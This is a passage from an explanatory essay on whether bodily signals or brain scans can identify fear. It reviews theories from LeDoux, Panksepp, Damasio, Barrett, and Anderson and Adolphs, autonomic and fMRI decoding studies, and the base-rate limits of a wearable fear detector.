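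In this account, the body contributes to fear, but feeling fear is not the same as feeling the body. LeDoux and Brown therefore predict that damage to the circuits for defence or body sensing would weaken fear without abolishing it. They think studies of patients with autonomic failure, whose nerves no longer regulate the internal organs properly, fit this prediction better than they fit Damasio's theory, because these patients differ from other people mainly in how strongly they feel. Damasio could reply, as he did to Cannon, by pointing to signals from the muscles and the blood.

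LeDoux and Pine also point out that people fear starvation, freezing to death and a life without meaning. These fears need not involve the circuits that evolved for escaping predators, so an instrument that detected only activity in those circuits would miss them.

LeDoux thinks the best evidence of fear is what people say they feel. *The hatching of consciousness* (2021) describes verbal report as his gold standard, against which researchers can calibrate other signs. A brain scan might provide such a sign, since prefrontal and parietal areas become active when people are aware of a visual threat but not when they are unaware of it. The wristband could at most show that the woman's body is preparing to deal with a threat.

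LeDoux leaves open the possibility that creatures without language feel something. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* (2024) outlines his 2021 proposal, which distinguishes three kinds of consciousness: consciousness that includes oneself, consciousness of facts, and a simpler kind that depends on procedural memory, the memory behind skills and habits. In his view, emotions require the first kind, so an animal might be conscious without being capable of fear in his sense.

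A review of LeDoux's *The Four Realms of Existence* objects that if consciousness is only the re-representation of mental contents, as the theory holds, it is unclear why it should be anything more than another piece of cognition. Even if a scanner detected the re-representation, there would then still be doubt about whether it had detected a feeling.

### Drugs that calm behaviour

LeDoux and Pine think the distinction between defence and fear explains why researchers have found so few new drugs for anxiety. Laboratories usually begin with rodents, which avoid bright, open places where a predator could catch them. If a drug makes the animals spend more time in the open, researchers consider it as a possible treatment for anxious people. But if the circuits for defence and feeling are separate, a drug could make rodents bolder without making people feel less anxious.

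Their main example is drugs that block the receptors for corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH), which helps organise the body's response to stress. These drugs reduce defensive behaviour in animals, and researchers have replicated the rodent findings over 20 years. The drugs also reach their target in people, but they have helped patients very little.

This fits the two-system view, but it compares the behaviour of rodents with the feelings of people, so both the species and the measure differ. The drugs may have failed because human brains differ from rodent brains, or because a patient's long-lasting anxiety differs from a healthy mouse's caution. Better evidence would come from patients who took a drug, avoided fewer situations and sweated less, but felt as anxious as before. LeDoux and Pine acknowledge that nobody knows how far the partial effects of existing drugs reflect changes in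 behaviour rather than in feeling.

Some drugs, including benzodiazepines and SSRI antidepressants, make people feel less anxious. LeDoux and Pine suggest that these drugs may work by blunting emotion in general, or by affecting attention and memory. If so, even a patient's sincere report of relief would not show that the drug had acted specifically on anxiety.

*The Danger of LeDoux and Pine's Two-System Framework for Fear*, a letter in response, defends the older behavioural and physiological measures. It points out that they have helped researchers predict which treatments will work, and that psychiatry moved away from self-report because it is open to bias, only roughly quantitative and unavailable from anyone without language. The letter also claims that, on the two-system view, these measures should not predict how people feel at all. That goes too far, because LeDoux and Pine think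 the defensive circuits influence fear indirectly, so they should expect some correlation between the measures and the feeling.

### Panksepp: feeling below the cortex

*Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* (2023) groups LeDoux with Barrett because both hold that activity in circuits below the cortex is not enough for an emotional feeling. Panksepp thought such activity was enough. In *Cross-Species affective neuroscience decoding of the primal affective experiences of humans* (2011), he described seven core emotional systems that mammals share. He wrote their names in capitals, such as FEAR and PLAY, to distinguish them from the everyday words.

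For Panksepp, a raw feeling is the experience that comes with activity in one of these systems, before any thought about it. A person can then use the cortex to reflect on the feeling and name it. Because he believed the same system produces both the behaviour and the feeling, he thought scientists could find the sources of human feeling by studying animal behaviour.

Panksepp and Damasio both think feeling begins below the cortex. Panksepp thinks activity in the circuits that start an emotional response is already felt, while Damasio thinks feeling begins only later, when the brain maps the resulting changes in the body.

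Panksepp's best-known evidence comes from experiments in which animals learn to control electrical stimulation of their own brains, for example with a lever. He inferred that the stimulation feels good at sites where they work to start it and bad at sites where they work to stop it. If he was right, this behavior measures valence without self-report.

LeDoux and Brown reject this kind of inference. They accept that nonverbal behaviour can show that an animal is awake and that it can remember and solve problems. But it generally can't show that the animal feels anything, because brains do some remembering and problem-solving without consciousness. On this reasoning, the current may strengthen whatever the rat did just before it, and the rat would then keep pressing the lever whether or not it enjoyed the result.

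LeDoux and Brown also object to the idea of a raw feeling. They quote Panksepp, who describes such states as "perhaps truly unconscious" and without "reflective awareness" but also says that they "give us a specific feeling". LeDoux and Brown find it hard to imagine a feeling that its owner does not know about, or to see how anyone could test for one. They add that the argument from animals relies on the similarity between animal and human circuits, and they are not convinced that these circuits produce feelings even in humans.

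Panksepp answered these doubts by pointing to people who report emotions during such stimulation, which makes it reasonable to suspect something similar in a rat that presses a lever to stop the current. This makes lever pressing a more credible marker of feeling, but the argument depends on verbal report, and LeDoux can still attribute the feeling to the patient's cortex.

A 2017 commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* defends Panksepp in another way, arguing that LeDoux and Brown demand too much when they require an abstract representation of the self. An animal that approaches or avoids an object may already have an implicit sense of itself in relation to that object, and this could support a feeling much simpler than human fear. This weakens the claim that only a sophisticated self can be afraid, but it doesn't show that approach and avoidance involve feeling, since even a microscopic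 worm approaches some smells and avoids others.

An animal's lever presses show whether it wants more or less of a state, but not how closely that state resembles what the woman in the waiting room calls fear, which includes thoughts about illness and the months ahead. They also can't settle the disagreement between Panksepp and Damasio, because the current changes the animal's body as well, and the brain then maps those changes.

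### Anderson and Adolphs: emotions by their functions

Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, define emotions without mentioning feelings, which lets them look for emotions even in flies. For them, an emotion is a state of the central nervous system. Certain events trigger it, and it causes changes in behaviour, the body and thinking. In people, it also causes feelings and reports of feelings. Damasio uses the word "emotion" for the responses themselves, not the state that produces them. Anderson and Adolphs also reject James's order of events. On their account, the hiker's trembling and her feeling of fear are parallel effects of one state, although the trembling can feed back and alter that state.

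They identify these states by features that simple reflexes lack:

- Scalability: the state comes in degrees, and a higher degree can bring a different behaviour. An octopus camouflages itself when a threat is distant, then squirts ink and jets away when it comes close.
- Valence: opposite states produce opposite behaviours, such as approach and withdrawal. A male fruit fly extends one wing horizontally to court a female but raises both wings to threaten a rival.
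- Persistence: the state outlasts whatever set it off. Fruit flies stay unusually active after repeated puffs of air have stopped.
- Generalisation: a state that begins in one situation affects behaviour in another. After researchers shook honeybees vigorously, the bees behaved more pessimistically in a test with ambiguous smells.

To show that a single state causes several effects, a researcher has to interfere with that state. Anderson and Adolphs illustrate this with the fruit fly's internal clock. Altering a gene in the clock changes many daily rhythms together, while altering one of the clock's outputs leaves the others unchanged. Researchers have run a similar test for aggression in flies. Activating or inhibiting a small cluster of neurons changes several kinds of aggressive behaviour together and in the same direction.

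In the waiting room, a researcher might find that the woman is in a state that quickens her pulse, makes her jump when a door slams and leads her to interpret a nurse's neutral remark as bad news. If that state lasted for an hour after she sat down, climbing the stairs would be a poor explanation for it, and the researcher would have good evidence of an emotion in Anderson and Adolphs's sense.

All of these features concern what a state does, so they leave open whether she feels it. A state could come in degrees, outlast its trigger and bias later choices without feeling like anything. Anderson and Adolphs accept this. They think emotion states cause feelings in humans, may cause different experiences in some animals and "may cause none at all in yet other species". They compare the study of emotion to the study of vision, in which scientists have learned a great deal from animals without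 first explaining conscious sight.

Adolphs and Anderson hold that verbal report is at present the only way to assess feelings. In *Rediscovering Emotion in the Brain* (2018), they add that scientists lack good criteria for studying conscious experience in animals. In *How should neuroscience study emotions?*, part of a debate with Barrett, Adolphs distinguishes an emotion from the concept of it. He thinks concepts let people think and talk about their emotions, whereas Barrett thinks concepts help turn a bodily state into fear.

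The proposed features of emotion may also fit states that are not emotions. A fever comes in degrees, makes people irritable, and changes their appetite, sleep and concentration for days, yet few people would call it an emotion. Anderson and Adolphs offer the features only as a starting point, and allow that a behaviour may show some but not others.

Anderson and Adolphs disagree with LeDoux partly about words. LeDoux (2015) studies how animals detect and respond to threats without first settling whether they feel anything. Anderson and Adolphs do much the same with flies, but call the subject emotion. The more serious disagreement is about causes. Anderson and Adolphs think one central state produces both a frightened person's behaviour and her report of fear, while LeDoux assigns them to separate systems that influence each other. The test Anderson and Adolphs apply to the fly's clock could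 help here too. If they are right, a drug that acted on the central state in people should change their defensive behaviour and their reports of fear together.

The table lists the evidence that each researcher would look for in the woman's case.

| | Does she feel anything? | Is it pleasant or unpleasant? | Which emotion is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damasio | Wakefulness and strong activity in the brain's body maps, as markers | How far the mapped state is from what the body needs | The pattern of activity across the body maps |
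| Barrett | Her description and ratings; no bodily sign settles it | Her rating on a continuous scale | Her own label, or a pattern learned from her in similar situations |
| LeDoux | Her report, with prefrontal and parietal activity as a possible marker | Her report | Her report of how she understands her situation |
| Panksepp | Activity in one of the subcortical emotional systems | Whether animals work to start or stop stimulation of that system | Which of the seven systems is active |
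| Anderson and Adolphs | Her report, at present | Opposed behaviours, which show the valence of the state whether or not she feels it | The particular causes and effects of the state; the general features are not enough |

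## Can bodily signals tell one emotion from another?

To tell fear from anger by the body alone, an observer needs bodily changes that are both consistent and specific. A change is consistent if it happens nearly every time someone is afraid, and specific if it doesn't happen in other emotions. A racing heart could be consistent in fear without being specific to it. Researchers who believe in autonomic specificity therefore look for a combination of changes in the heart, skin, blood vessels and breathing that occurs in one emotion and no other.

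### The case for distinct patterns

The best-known evidence comes from *Autonomic Nervous System Activity Distinguishes among Emotions* (Ekman, Levenson and Friesen, 1983), which reports an experiment on 12 professional actors and four scientists who studied the face. The researchers chose these people because the tasks were less likely to frustrate or embarrass them and so add unwanted emotions. They studied surprise, disgust, sadness, anger, fear and happiness, and recorded heart rate, the temperature of a finger on each hand, muscle tension in the forearm and the skin's electrical resistance, which falls when people sweat.

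In one task, Ekman coached each person to move particular facial muscles while looking in a mirror, without naming the emotion. For fear, they raised their brows and pulled them together, lifted their upper eyelids and stretched their lips back towards their ears. Participants held each face for ten seconds, and the researchers compared the readings with those from a face that expressed no emotion. In the other task, participants relived an emotional episode for 30 seconds and then rated what they had felt.

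Across the facial and reliving tasks, heart rate rose by about 8 beats a minute in anger and fear, and by 2.6 in happiness. In the facial task, the researchers could sort the six emotions into three groups using heart rate and finger temperature. Heart rate rose more in anger, fear and sadness than in happiness, disgust and surprise. Fingers warmed most in anger, which distinguished it from fear and sadness. In the reliving task, sadness stood out because skin resistance fell further, although one unusual participant had a large influence on that figure.

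The difference between anger and fear is the most interesting of these, but it is small for an instrument to rely on. Averaged over both tasks, anger warmed the fingers by about 0.1°C. The three groups also don't separate fear from sadness, or happiness from disgust. The patterns differed between the two tasks, so part of each pattern may come from the task rather than the emotion.

The results also depended on which data the team kept. They kept facial data only if a video showed that the person had moved the right muscles. They kept a relived emotion only if the person rated it at the midpoint of the scale or higher and reported no other emotion of similar strength, which left 55.8% of the data from that task. When they put the discarded data back, they could still distinguish positive from negative emotions, but could no longer distinguish any of the negative emotions from one another.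 Ekman and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had missed these distinctions because they had not checked whether people were in the intended state. This is reasonable because people who feel no anger can't show what anger does to the body. However, a detector in a hospital would also have to handle weak and mixed emotions.

In her notes at How Emotions Are Made, Barrett gives a different explanation for the warm fingers in the experiment. She says blood vessels widen to make it easier to move the arms and legs whenever people face a demanding situation they feel able to cope with. If she is right, a confident student about to sit an exam could have the same warm fingers as someone who is furious.

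In a 1990 follow-up by Levenson, Ekman and Friesen, anger, fear and sadness again raised heart rate equally, but this time happiness did not differ reliably from sadness, according to Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*. Levenson then reviewed his team's work in *Autonomic Nervous System Differences among Emotions*. He claimed only a "limited set" of differences and reported that other researchers had found evidence for five of them.

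Sylvia Kreibig later made the broadest case for specificity in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (2010). She reviewed 134 publications and found "considerable" specificity, provided that researchers consider subtypes of emotions, such as disgust at contamination and disgust at mutilated bodies. Subtypes could explain why experiments disagree, because if two kinds of disgust affect the heart differently, averaging them would hide both patterns. But dividing emotions into subtypes after seeing the data also makes it easier to find a pattern, and it leaves fewer experiments on each subtype.

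Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, object that Kreibig summarised the typical response in each emotion without defining in numbers what counted as typical, and without giving larger studies more weight. An experiment on ten people could therefore count as much as one on a hundred. Quigley and Barrett (2014), in *Is there consistency and specificity of autonomic changes during emotional episodes?*, examined Kreibig's review, along with earlier meta-analyses and pattern studies, and found only "minimal evidence" of consistent and specific responses across studies.

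### Schachter and Singer's adrenaline experiment

The psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed in 1962 that emotions don't need distinct bodily patterns, because a person interprets physical arousal in light of the situation. They injected volunteers with adrenaline and told some to expect its real effects, such as a pounding heart, while leaving others without a correct explanation. Each volunteer then waited with an actor who behaved either playfully or angrily. Schachter and Singer predicted that volunteers who could not explain their arousal would be more likely to share the actor's apparent emotion.

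The results were weak. Volunteers without an explanation tended to report more of the expected emotion than those who knew what the drug would do, but they did not differ clearly from volunteers given a placebo. Marshall and Zimbardo later failed to replicate the result with the playful actor. Maslach found that unexplained arousal tended to feel unpleasant however the actor behaved.

Even a strong result would not have ruled out autonomic specificity. An adrenaline injection puts everyone into roughly the same bodily state, so the experiment could show only that people interpret that state in different ways, not that ordinary fear and anger produce the same state. To test that, researchers have to induce each emotion and measure the body, as Ekman and colleagues did.

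### Combining 202 experiments

Siegel, Barrett and colleagues combined 202 such experiments in a meta-analysis. In each experiment, researchers tried to cause an emotion in healthy adults in a laboratory and compared their bodily activity with a resting baseline. There were enough results to analyse anger, fear, happiness, sadness, disgust and neutral conditions.

To compare heart rate with sweating, the team converted each result into an effect size, the average change from baseline divided by the spread of the readings. If fear raised the average pulse by 8 beats a minute and the spread was 16, the effect size would be 0.5. The team then averaged the effect sizes for each bodily measure in each emotion, giving larger studies more weight.

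On average across the emotion categories, 59.4% of the autonomic variables increased. This shows that the films, memories and provocations used in laboratories affect the body. But the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish any one emotion from the others.

The team also asked how far the experiments on a single emotion disagreed. Some disagreement is inevitable, because each experiment tests a limited number of people. To find out whether there was more than chance would produce, they calculated a statistic called *Q*, which adds up the squared distances between each study's result and the average, giving more weight to the more precise studies. If only chance were at work, *Q* would be about *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of results. Two further statistics follow from it:

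*H*² = *Q* / (*k* − 1)

*I*² = (*H*² − 1) / *H*² × 100%

Suppose 21 results on fear and heart rate gave a *Q* of 40. Chance alone would give about 20, so *H*² is 2 and *I*² is 50%. About half the variation between results would reflect real differences between the experiments. For 54% of their averages, Siegel and colleagues found an *I*² of at least 30%, which they consider moderate to substantial. Differences in method, such as whether the researchers used films or imagined scenes, explained little of the variation. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, made the average effects even smaller.

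These results fit Barrett's view that the body's response in fear depends on what the situation requires. They do not confirm it directly, as Siegel and colleagues acknowledge, because few of the experiments systematically varied the situation or measured the body's energy needs. *I*² compares the results of whole experiments, so it can't show how much fear differs between people or within one person from day to day.

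The meta-analysis is also a weak test of Ekman's claim about warm fingers, because only six of its 739 effect sizes concerned temperature, while 244 concerned heart rate. It is good evidence that the common measures, taken one at a time, do not separate the emotions, but it includes much less evidence on some of the other measures.

A pattern might still exist in the combination of measures. For example, fear and anger could raise heart rate and sweating by overlapping amounts but differ in the ratio of the two increases. To look for such patterns, Siegel and colleagues trained a computer program to separate each of the 15 possible pairs of six categories, including neutral. They split the data into ten parts, trained the program on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test.

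Most experiments had recorded only a few measures, so more than half of the values were missing. The team filled the gaps with the kind of algorithm that Netflix uses to predict how a viewer would rate a film from the few ratings available. It works well if a small number of underlying causes produce all the values, which is plausible if emotions drive bodily changes, but the filled-in values are still estimates. The program was also sorting the average results of experiments, whereas a wristband would have to classify one person at one moment. This part of the study is therefore less informative than the averages. Siegel and colleagues concluded from the two analyses that no emotion corresponds one-to-one with a pattern of autonomic activity.

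They also argue that even a successful program would not have found a bodily fingerprint, because it only has to place each case closer to one emotion's summary than to another's. The summary, like Barrett's average heart rate in fear, may match no real case. This objection matters less to someone building a detector, who needs the program to be right about new cases even if no two cases of fear look alike.

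The patterns change from one laboratory to the next, which is a more serious problem for anyone building a detector. Siegel and colleagues describe two experiments, by Stephens and colleagues in 2010 and by Kragel and LaBar in 2013, that used the same music and film clips. Each team found patterns that separated the emotions within its own data, but the two sets of patterns did not match. A detector built from the first experiment would therefore have been unreliable in the second.

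### Stronger emotions and shorter moments

According to Siegel and colleagues, Levenson thinks negative results like these may occur because laboratory methods, such as showing people still pictures, are too weak to produce the full bodily response. Strong emotions in everyday life might have clear patterns that mild laboratory emotions lack. He also thinks researchers may need to measure the nerves of the gut, which is very difficult.

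Ekman's data give this reply some support, since the distinctions among negative emotions appeared only in the trials that met the team's checks. But Siegel and colleagues rated how rigorously each experiment had induced the emotion, and differences in rigor explained little of the disagreement. Even the most rigorous experiments may have been too mild, though, because ethics rules limit how badly a researcher can frighten a volunteer. To make the reply testable, its supporters would need to state in advance how strong an emotion has to be before its pattern appears. If fear has to be as strong as real terror, the pattern might help to identify terror, but it would be little use for a patient who is quietly worried about a test result.

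Another possible explanation is that the patterns are brief. Most researchers average the body's activity over a whole film clip, which could hide a response that lasts a few seconds. Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022) therefore analysed eight bodily signals second by second in *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*. They showed 45 healthy older adults five videos of about 90 seconds, chosen to cause awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love. They then used a computer to group similar moments, without giving it information about which video each moment came from.

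In the data averaged over all participants, the computer found five bodily states, and each was the most common state during a different video. The match was very close for some emotions. Every second of the awe video fell into one state, and 92% of the sadness video fell into another.

Individual participants showed much weaker patterns, so an observer with one person's readings would often have guessed the wrong emotion. On average, participants spent 43% of the awe video in the awe state, 30% of the sadness video in the sadness state and 24% of the nurturant love video in the nurturant love state. Dividing their time equally among the five states would have put 20% in each. Time spent in a state was also unrelated to how strongly people said they felt the emotion.

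The study also used only one video per emotion. The awe video showed landscapes, and the disgust video showed someone removing wax from an ear. A state that was common during the wax video could be the body's response to disgust or to that particular video. Pasquini and colleagues obtained the same states after allowing for brightness, contrast and sound, but the pace of the story or people's interest in it could also affect breathing and heart rate. To attribute the state to disgust, they would have needed to find it during a second disgusting video as well.

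### Twelve teams and 30 volunteers

In *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025) describe a competition they organised, which included a test of this kind. Earlier successes had been hard to interpret. Picard's team had reported 81% accuracy at identifying which of eight emotions a person was trying to produce, and Haag's team had reported 90% for valence and 97% for arousal. But each team had studied only one person, so neither study showed whether its method would work on anyone else. The percentages also measured different things, because Haag's team counted a prediction as correct if it fell within a range of ratings that other people had given the same pictures.

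In the competition, 12 teams worked with the same data from 30 volunteers in Germany. Each volunteer had watched eight videos, two meant to evoke each of fear, boredom, relaxation and amusement. While watching, they used a joystick to rate how pleasant (valence) and how activated (arousal) they felt on nine-point scales. Sensors recorded the heart, pulse, sweating, breathing and skin temperature, along with activity in a shoulder muscle and the muscles used for smiling and frowning. The teams trained decoders to predict the valence and arousal ratings from these signals. They did not have to identify which emotion a volunteer felt, such as fear or amusement.

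Coles and colleagues compared each decoder with a program that guessed at random and with one that ignored the body and always predicted the average rating from the training data. Random guessing is easy to beat, because if most ratings are near the middle of the scale, a program that always answers "five" will do better. A decoder has to beat the program that predicts the average to show that it may have learned something from the body.

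All 12 teams beat random guessing in all four tests. They beat the average rating in 46% of the tests, and the results depended on what was new to the decoder:

| What the decoder had to predict | Teams that beat the average rating |
|---|---|
| Ratings from people it had not seen | 7 of 12 |
| Later parts of videos whose beginnings it had seen | 7 of 12 |
| Ratings during an emotion it had not seen | 5 of 12 |
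| Ratings during a second video for an emotion it had seen | 3 of 12 |

The last row is the most relevant to autonomic specificity. If fear had a stable bodily pattern, a decoder trained on responses to one frightening video should have worked on responses to another. Nine of the 12 teams did no better than a program that used no bodily data. This doesn't prove that no stable pattern exists, since the three successful teams may have found one that the others missed, and one video per emotion is little training data.

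The organisers then chose three promising decoders and replaced the bodily signals with random noise. Accuracy fell in all but one of the tests, so these decoders were using the signals. But the real signals improved predictions by at most 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. For example, if a volunteer rated her arousal as 7, that improvement might move a prediction from 5 to 5.33. This would hardly help anyone understand how she felt, even though these decoders were among the best and used more sensors than a wristband has.

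The competition also showed how easily a researcher could draw the wrong conclusion from a single decoder. One team's decoder predicted ratings better for new people than for later parts of the videos, which might suggest that people share the same bodily patterns, but another team's decoder did the reverse with the same data.

### The FEEL benchmark

A larger collection of data produces higher scores, but they are harder to interpret. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 kinds of model on 19 public datasets, using the skin conductance and optical pulse signals that many wristbands record. The models predicted whether arousal was high or low, whether valence was positive or negative, and which of the four combinations applied. They did not predict named emotions, so even a perfect score would not show that they could tell fear from anger.

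Singh and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. A perfect model scores 1. For arousal, the best model scored 0.99 on one dataset and 0.45 on another. For valence, the best scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. On the Coles competition dataset, one of the 19 datasets, the best models scored 0.47 for arousal and 0.54 for valence.

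Some of the high scores may come from models recognising what people were doing rather than what they felt. In WESAD, the dataset behind the 0.98, 15 people read neutral text, watched funny clips, meditated and took a stress test. The labels came from the task, so a model could do well by recognising how the body behaves during a stress test or meditation, whatever the person felt. In another dataset, people lifted a chair, jumped, walked and ran, and the labels again came from the task. The best model scored 0.88 for arousal, but it may only have been detecting exercise.

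An F1 score also depends on how common each label is. If 80% of the episodes in a dataset were high in arousal, a program that labeled every episode "high" would identify all the high-arousal episodes and be right 80% of the time. Its F1 score for that label would be 0.89, even though it used no bodily data.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on some datasets and tested them on others. Models trained on data from daily life reached 0.79 on laboratory data, but at most 0.49 on other data from daily life. We would expect the opposite if the models had learned how emotions affect the body in daily life. Models trained with task-based labels reached at most 0.63 on datasets where people had reported their own feelings. So a model can learn which task someone is doing and still predict their reported feelings poorly.

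### Why a fairly accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose, generously, that someone builds a fear detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It detects 80% of the episodes in which people are afraid, and correctly stays silent in 80% of the episodes in which they are not. (Specificity in this sense is a property of a test, and is separate from autonomic specificity.)

A hospital uses the detector in a waiting room where 10% of episodes involve fear. Out of 1,000 episodes, 100 involve fear, and the detector finds 80 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 20% of the other 900, which is 180. There are 260 alarms altogether, and 80 of them are correct:

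0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

A nurse who responded to every alarm in the waiting room would find a frightened patient less than a third of the time. The same detector's alarms would be correct 80% of the time in an experiment where half the episodes involved fear. For 90% of its waiting-room alarms to be correct, with no loss of sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 99%.

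The detector is more reliable when it doesn't signal fear. That would happen in 740 episodes, and in 720 of those, or 97%, the person would not be afraid. But only 10% of all the episodes involve fear, so a nurse who assumed that nobody was afraid would be right 90% of the time without the detector.

The calculation also assumes that the detector rules out fear as well in the hospital as it did in the laboratory. If it was trained to distinguish frightening films from relaxing ones, its training data may not have included anyone who had just climbed the stairs or had a fever. If 200 of the 900 episodes without fear involved exertion or illness, and the detector mistook 80% of these for fear, it would raise 160 false alarms in this group and 140 in the remaining 700 episodes. Only 80 of its 380 alarms, or 21%, would be correct.

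Medication can hide the bodily signs of an emotion or imitate them. Beta-blockers slow the heart, so a terrified patient who takes them may have an ordinary pulse, while a stimulant can make a calm patient's heart race. Nobody in Pasquini and colleagues' study was taking either kind of drug. Siegel and colleagues left out experiments that used noradrenaline injections or treadmill running to change the body's activity. These were sensible choices for studying emotion, but hospital patients are often ill or on medication. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis did not take health into account.

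A motion sensor, like the one Hoemann and colleagues used, would help identify when a patient's heart is racing because she climbed the stairs. It would not detect a fever or a dose of medicine, and her heart may still race for a while after she sits down.

### What would establish specificity

For a convincing test, researchers would have to train a decoder on fear and anger caused in several ways, such as films, memories and real events, and make no changes to it after seeing the results. They would have to test it on new people, in new situations and with emotions caused by a method not used in training, all at once. Coles and colleagues changed one thing at a time, and most of their teams failed even when only the video was new.

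Telling a frightened person from a relaxed one shows only that a decoder can detect arousal or unpleasantness. To show that it can identify fear, it would need to distinguish fear from anger and disgust at similar levels of arousal and unpleasantness, and from the effects of exercise, fever and common drugs. It would also have to be more accurate than a program using only how common each emotion is, by enough to be useful for one person on one occasion.

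If a decoder passed the test, Barrett could still say that it had found a statistical summary and that individual cases of fear vary. But the summary would be a useful marker of fear in people like those tested, although the researchers would probably have relied on self-reports to decide who was afraid. If strong, carefully checked emotions still produced patterns that failed to identify them in new situations, Levenson's explanation would become much harder to defend, and researchers would have good reason to look for the difference between fear and anger in the brain.

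## Can brain activity identify a feeling?

Suppose the woman from the waiting room is now in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks oxygen in the blood as a rough guide to how active each part of the brain is. The scan shows that her amygdala is unusually active. Many experiments link the amygdala to fear, so a researcher might conclude that she is afraid. Neuroscientists call this step from activity in a brain region to a mental state a reverse inference.

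How good the inference is depends on how often the region is active in people who are not afraid:

odds of fear after the scan = odds before the scan × P(active, if afraid) / P(active, if not afraid)

Suppose the amygdala is active in 80% of frightened people and in 70% of everyone else. If there was a 50% chance that a person was afraid before a scan, seeing an active amygdala raises it to 53%. If the amygdala were active in only 10% of people who were not afraid, the same scan would raise the chance to 89%.

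Activity in a whole brain region usually does little to identify a particular emotion. Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015) point out in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* that the regions most reliably active in emotion, including the amygdala and the front of the insula, respond in several emotions and during many tasks that involve perception or thinking but no particular emotion. A region contains many neurons with different functions, and its overall activity doesn't reveal which of them are active.

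### Fear without an amygdala

To be a criterion of fear, amygdala activity would have to occur only when people are afraid, and every time they are. The unseen pictures that LeDoux and Pine cite activate the amygdala in people who report no fear, which counts against the first condition. Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) tested the second condition in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*.

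One of their patients, a woman in her 40s known as SM, has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that has destroyed much of her amygdala on both sides. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that she had not felt terror since she developed the disease in adolescence. Snakes, spiders, horror films, haunted houses and being held up at knifepoint did not frighten her.

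The researchers asked SM and two other women with amygdala damage to take one deep breath of a gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which can cause up to a minute of panic. All three gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. SM cried for help. The women later described the experience as panic. Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked. John Wemmie, the senior researcher, had expected the opposite result, because he had found that a mouse's amygdala can detect carbon dioxide directly and produce fear.

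A test that counted fear only when the amygdala was active would therefore have missed some of the most obvious fear in the experiment. The amygdala still seems to matter for fear of things outside the body. Just before they inhaled the gas, many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up, but the patients showed no fear until they had inhaled it. So amygdala activity may indicate some kinds of fear. The Iowa team also suggested that the amygdala normally restrains panic, but three patients are too few to establish this.

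One could doubt that the women were afraid, because carbon dioxide makes people gasp whether or not they are frightened. The Psychologist discusses whether the patients felt fear as other people do, and points out that SM talks about fear appropriately in conversation, so she seems to understand the word. But the patients said the sensations were completely new to them, which is odd in SM's case if this was the same terror she had known as a child. Their words and behaviour together make fear the most likely explanation, but the evidence that the amygdala is unnecessary for fear still depends on what the patients reported.

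The result is consistent with both Damasio's and LeDoux's views, since neither thinks the amygdala itself produces the feeling of fear. On Damasio's account, suffocation would change the brain's body maps even without the amygdala.

### How a decoder reads a pattern

A decoder uses the pattern of activity across many places. For example, heat on the arm might produce activity of 3 at one spot in a region and 1 at another, while an upsetting photograph produces 1 and 3. The average is 2 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Subtracting the second reading from the first does distinguish them, giving 2 for heat and −2 for the photograph.

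Real decoders do this with far more spots. Researchers typically build one as follows:

1. They show volunteers many film clips, for example, and estimate how each clip changed the signal in every voxel, a small block of brain tissue. A map of one brain can have a million voxels. The researchers also correct for head movements.
2. They label each map. The label may be the emotion they intended to cause, an average rating from other people who saw the clip, or the volunteer's own report. The decoder learns to predict whatever the label records.
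3. They simplify the maps, either by keeping only some voxels or by combining voxels whose activity rises and falls together. With a million voxels and a few thousand maps, a program can almost always find some combination that fits by accident.
4. A program gives each voxel a weight, positive or negative, so that the weighted total predicts the label as closely as possible: score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … Here *x* is the activity in a voxel, *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant.
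5. They test the decoder on someone whose data played no part in the earlier steps. Often they leave out one person, train on the rest, predict that person's labels, and repeat this for everyone.
6. Ideally, they then fix the weights and try the decoder on a different scanner, or on feelings with a different cause.

If researchers choose the voxels using data from the people they will later test, the score will be too high. Even in a fair test, a decoder may succeed by detecting something other than the feeling. For example, if every frightening clip is dark, a decoder can learn to recognise darkness and still pass the fifth step, because dark clips affect the visual cortex in much the same way from person to person. The sixth step is more likely to reveal the mistake.

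### The earlier case for emotional patterns

In *Discrete Neural Signatures of Basic Emotions*, Saarimäki and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments using short films or mental imagery to cause disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, anger and surprise. Their decoders distinguished the six emotions, and worked across people and between films and imagery. A pattern that appears both when someone watches a frightening film and when she imagines something frightening can't just be a response to the pictures on the screen. In *Classification of emotion categories based on functional connectivity patterns*, 16 volunteers listened to one-minute emotional stories. A decoder based on how activity in different brain areas rose and fell together did better than chance for every emotion except sadness.

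Saarimäki and colleagues also found that emotions people experienced as similar had similar brain patterns, which they thought suggested a direct link between the patterns and the feelings. But emotions that feel alike also tend to have related meanings. Someone who imagines a frightening scene is thinking about danger and perhaps also feeling afraid, so the decoder could be detecting the thought rather than the feeling.

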